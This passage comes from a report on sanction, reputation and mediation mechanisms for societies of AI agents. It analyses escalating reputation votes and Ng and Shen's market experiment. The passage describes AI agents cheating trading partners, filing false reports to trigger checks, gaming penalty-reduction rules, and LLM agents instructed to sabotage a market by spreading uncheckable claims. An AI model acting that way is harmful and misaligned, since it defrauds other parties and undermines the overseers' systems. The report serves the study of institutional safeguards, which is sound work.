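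Under EscRepVote, good agents would stay in the system, but their reports would eventually stop counting. An honest agent whose reports are right 95% of the time falls below its starting score with its sixth mistake, after about 120 reports. After 1,000 reports its score is 0.20, compared with 0.95 under RepVote. Experiments lasting 15 rounds are too short to reveal this problem, and a platform that runs for months would probably need to let old mistakes expire.

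When most agents are bad, the danger is that they will trigger too many checks. Under EscRepVote, a bad agent's first false report triggers a check by itself. The next needs two such reports, then four, then seven, so each bad agent can account for at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/7 + …

checks, or about 2.4, if it never files a true report and every check rejects its false ones. This limit applies to each agent, so the total still grows with the number of bad agents. Suppose they target only compliant agents, and each check has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a violation. Ignoring the credibility that bad agents gain from those mistakes, the rough results for 100 agents are:

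| Bad agents | Checks per compliant agent | Compliant agents wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 50 | 2.4 | 22% |
| 90 | 21 | 89% |

The scoring rule is the same in each row, but it offers little protection when there are 90 bad agents. A more accurate checker would help most there.

One experiment did change the share of bad agents, although those agents didn't file reports or respond to incentives. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market in which 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents made different goods and had to trade to earn anything. An agent could cheat by accepting goods and sending nothing back. Every 50 rounds, Ng and Shen added programmed agents that always cheated, until these agents made up 47% of the market. The table shows an honest agent's average earnings in each 50-round period under six of the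 eight systems.

| Share of programmed cheats | 0% | 18% | 31% | 47% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional mediator | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 |
| Regulator with escalating fines | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 |
| No system | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 |
| Paying to punish | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 |

The regulator made no difference when there were no programmed cheats, but it kept honest agents' earnings steady as cheating spread. In every period, reputation scores did worse than having no system. Each new group of cheats looked completely trustworthy at first because every agent started with a perfect score of 1. An agent lost 10% of its current score each time it cheated, so a newcomer could cheat six times before its score fell below 0.5.

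Agents that could pay to punish each other had the worst results throughout. Ng and Shen say that these agents left the punishing to others, but this can't fully explain why they earned so much less than agents with no system, because if nobody had punished, both groups should have earned about the same. Agents may have wasted money punishing each other even before the cheats arrived, and each unit spent on punishment destroyed 3 units of someone else's earnings.

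Agents also rarely filed complaints, although a successful one gained the victim 2 units after the filing fee and a failed one lost the victim 3. Filing was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 60%, and the adjudicator could check complaints against the public record of trades. Agents again passed up a penalty that would have benefited them.

The mediator carried out trades for agents that asked it to, so if both sides used it, neither could cheat. It didn't need to detect or punish anyone. Honest agents' earnings under this system rose as cheats joined, but this may be only because the newcomers provided more trading opportunities. When Ng and Shen replaced the programmed cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the market, the first version raised honest agents' earnings. The most damaging version lowered them by 13%, partly by spreading uncheckable claims about other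 agents' motives.

Ng and Shen ran each system only once, so small differences between rows may be chance.

### Proportion, repair and evidence

*Institutional AI*, a 2026 paper, argues that well-calibrated sanctions can make compliance each agent's best choice, whatever its own preferences. But such sanctions change behaviour only if agents choose what is best for them, which Huynh and colleagues' models often failed to do.

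Some agents keep no memory from one session to the next, so they can't learn from a past penalty. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, therefore uses sanctions for containment as well as deterrence. Limiting how often an agent can contribute, or suspending some of its privileges, reduces the harm it can do even if its behaviour never improves.

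The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that sanctions need institutions that make them understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. It does not call for more punishment, and warns that sanctions can set off cascades of further punishment. It also points out that agents that are individually well aligned can produce harmful results as a group.

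Proportionate penalties limit the harm from mistakes. Suppose a violation gains an agent one round's earnings and the platform catches half of all violations. By Becker's condition, a suspension of slightly more than two rounds is enough to deter the violation. Permanent removal with ten rounds left takes away about five times as much as necessary, and an agent removed by mistake loses all ten rounds too. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspensions or reduced visibility as alternatives, but note that milder penalties also give agents less reason to comply.

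Reversible penalties give an agent a reason to improve. Some agents in the July 2026 incident had no such reason because they believed they had already been disqualified. Ng and Shen's regulator lowered an agent's penalty level after two rounds of good behaviour. An agent could exploit this rule by behaving well just long enough to have its penalty lowered, but the agents programmed to cheat never tried to do so.

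*Deliberative Curation* also allows for repair after honest failures. A malfunctioning agent loses some of its voting weight, and its contributions go into a low-priority queue. The malfunction doesn't count towards harsher sanctions, so the agent can return to full participation once its operator has fixed the fault.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that other agents should restrict their dealings with an offender only after someone has verified the violation, and should lift the restrictions once the offender has put things right. The idea comes from a hunting band whose members, including those of low status, shunned an accomplished hunter until the hunter rejoined the group. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether disapproval from other AI agents changes an agent's later behaviour.

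The position paper *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes settling such questions with experiments that compare institutions among AI agents doing scientific research together, and that vary the make-up of the group. For an overseer choosing a reporting system, the most useful experiment would vary the share of bad agents from very few to a large majority, and would let those agents file false reports and adapt to penalties.
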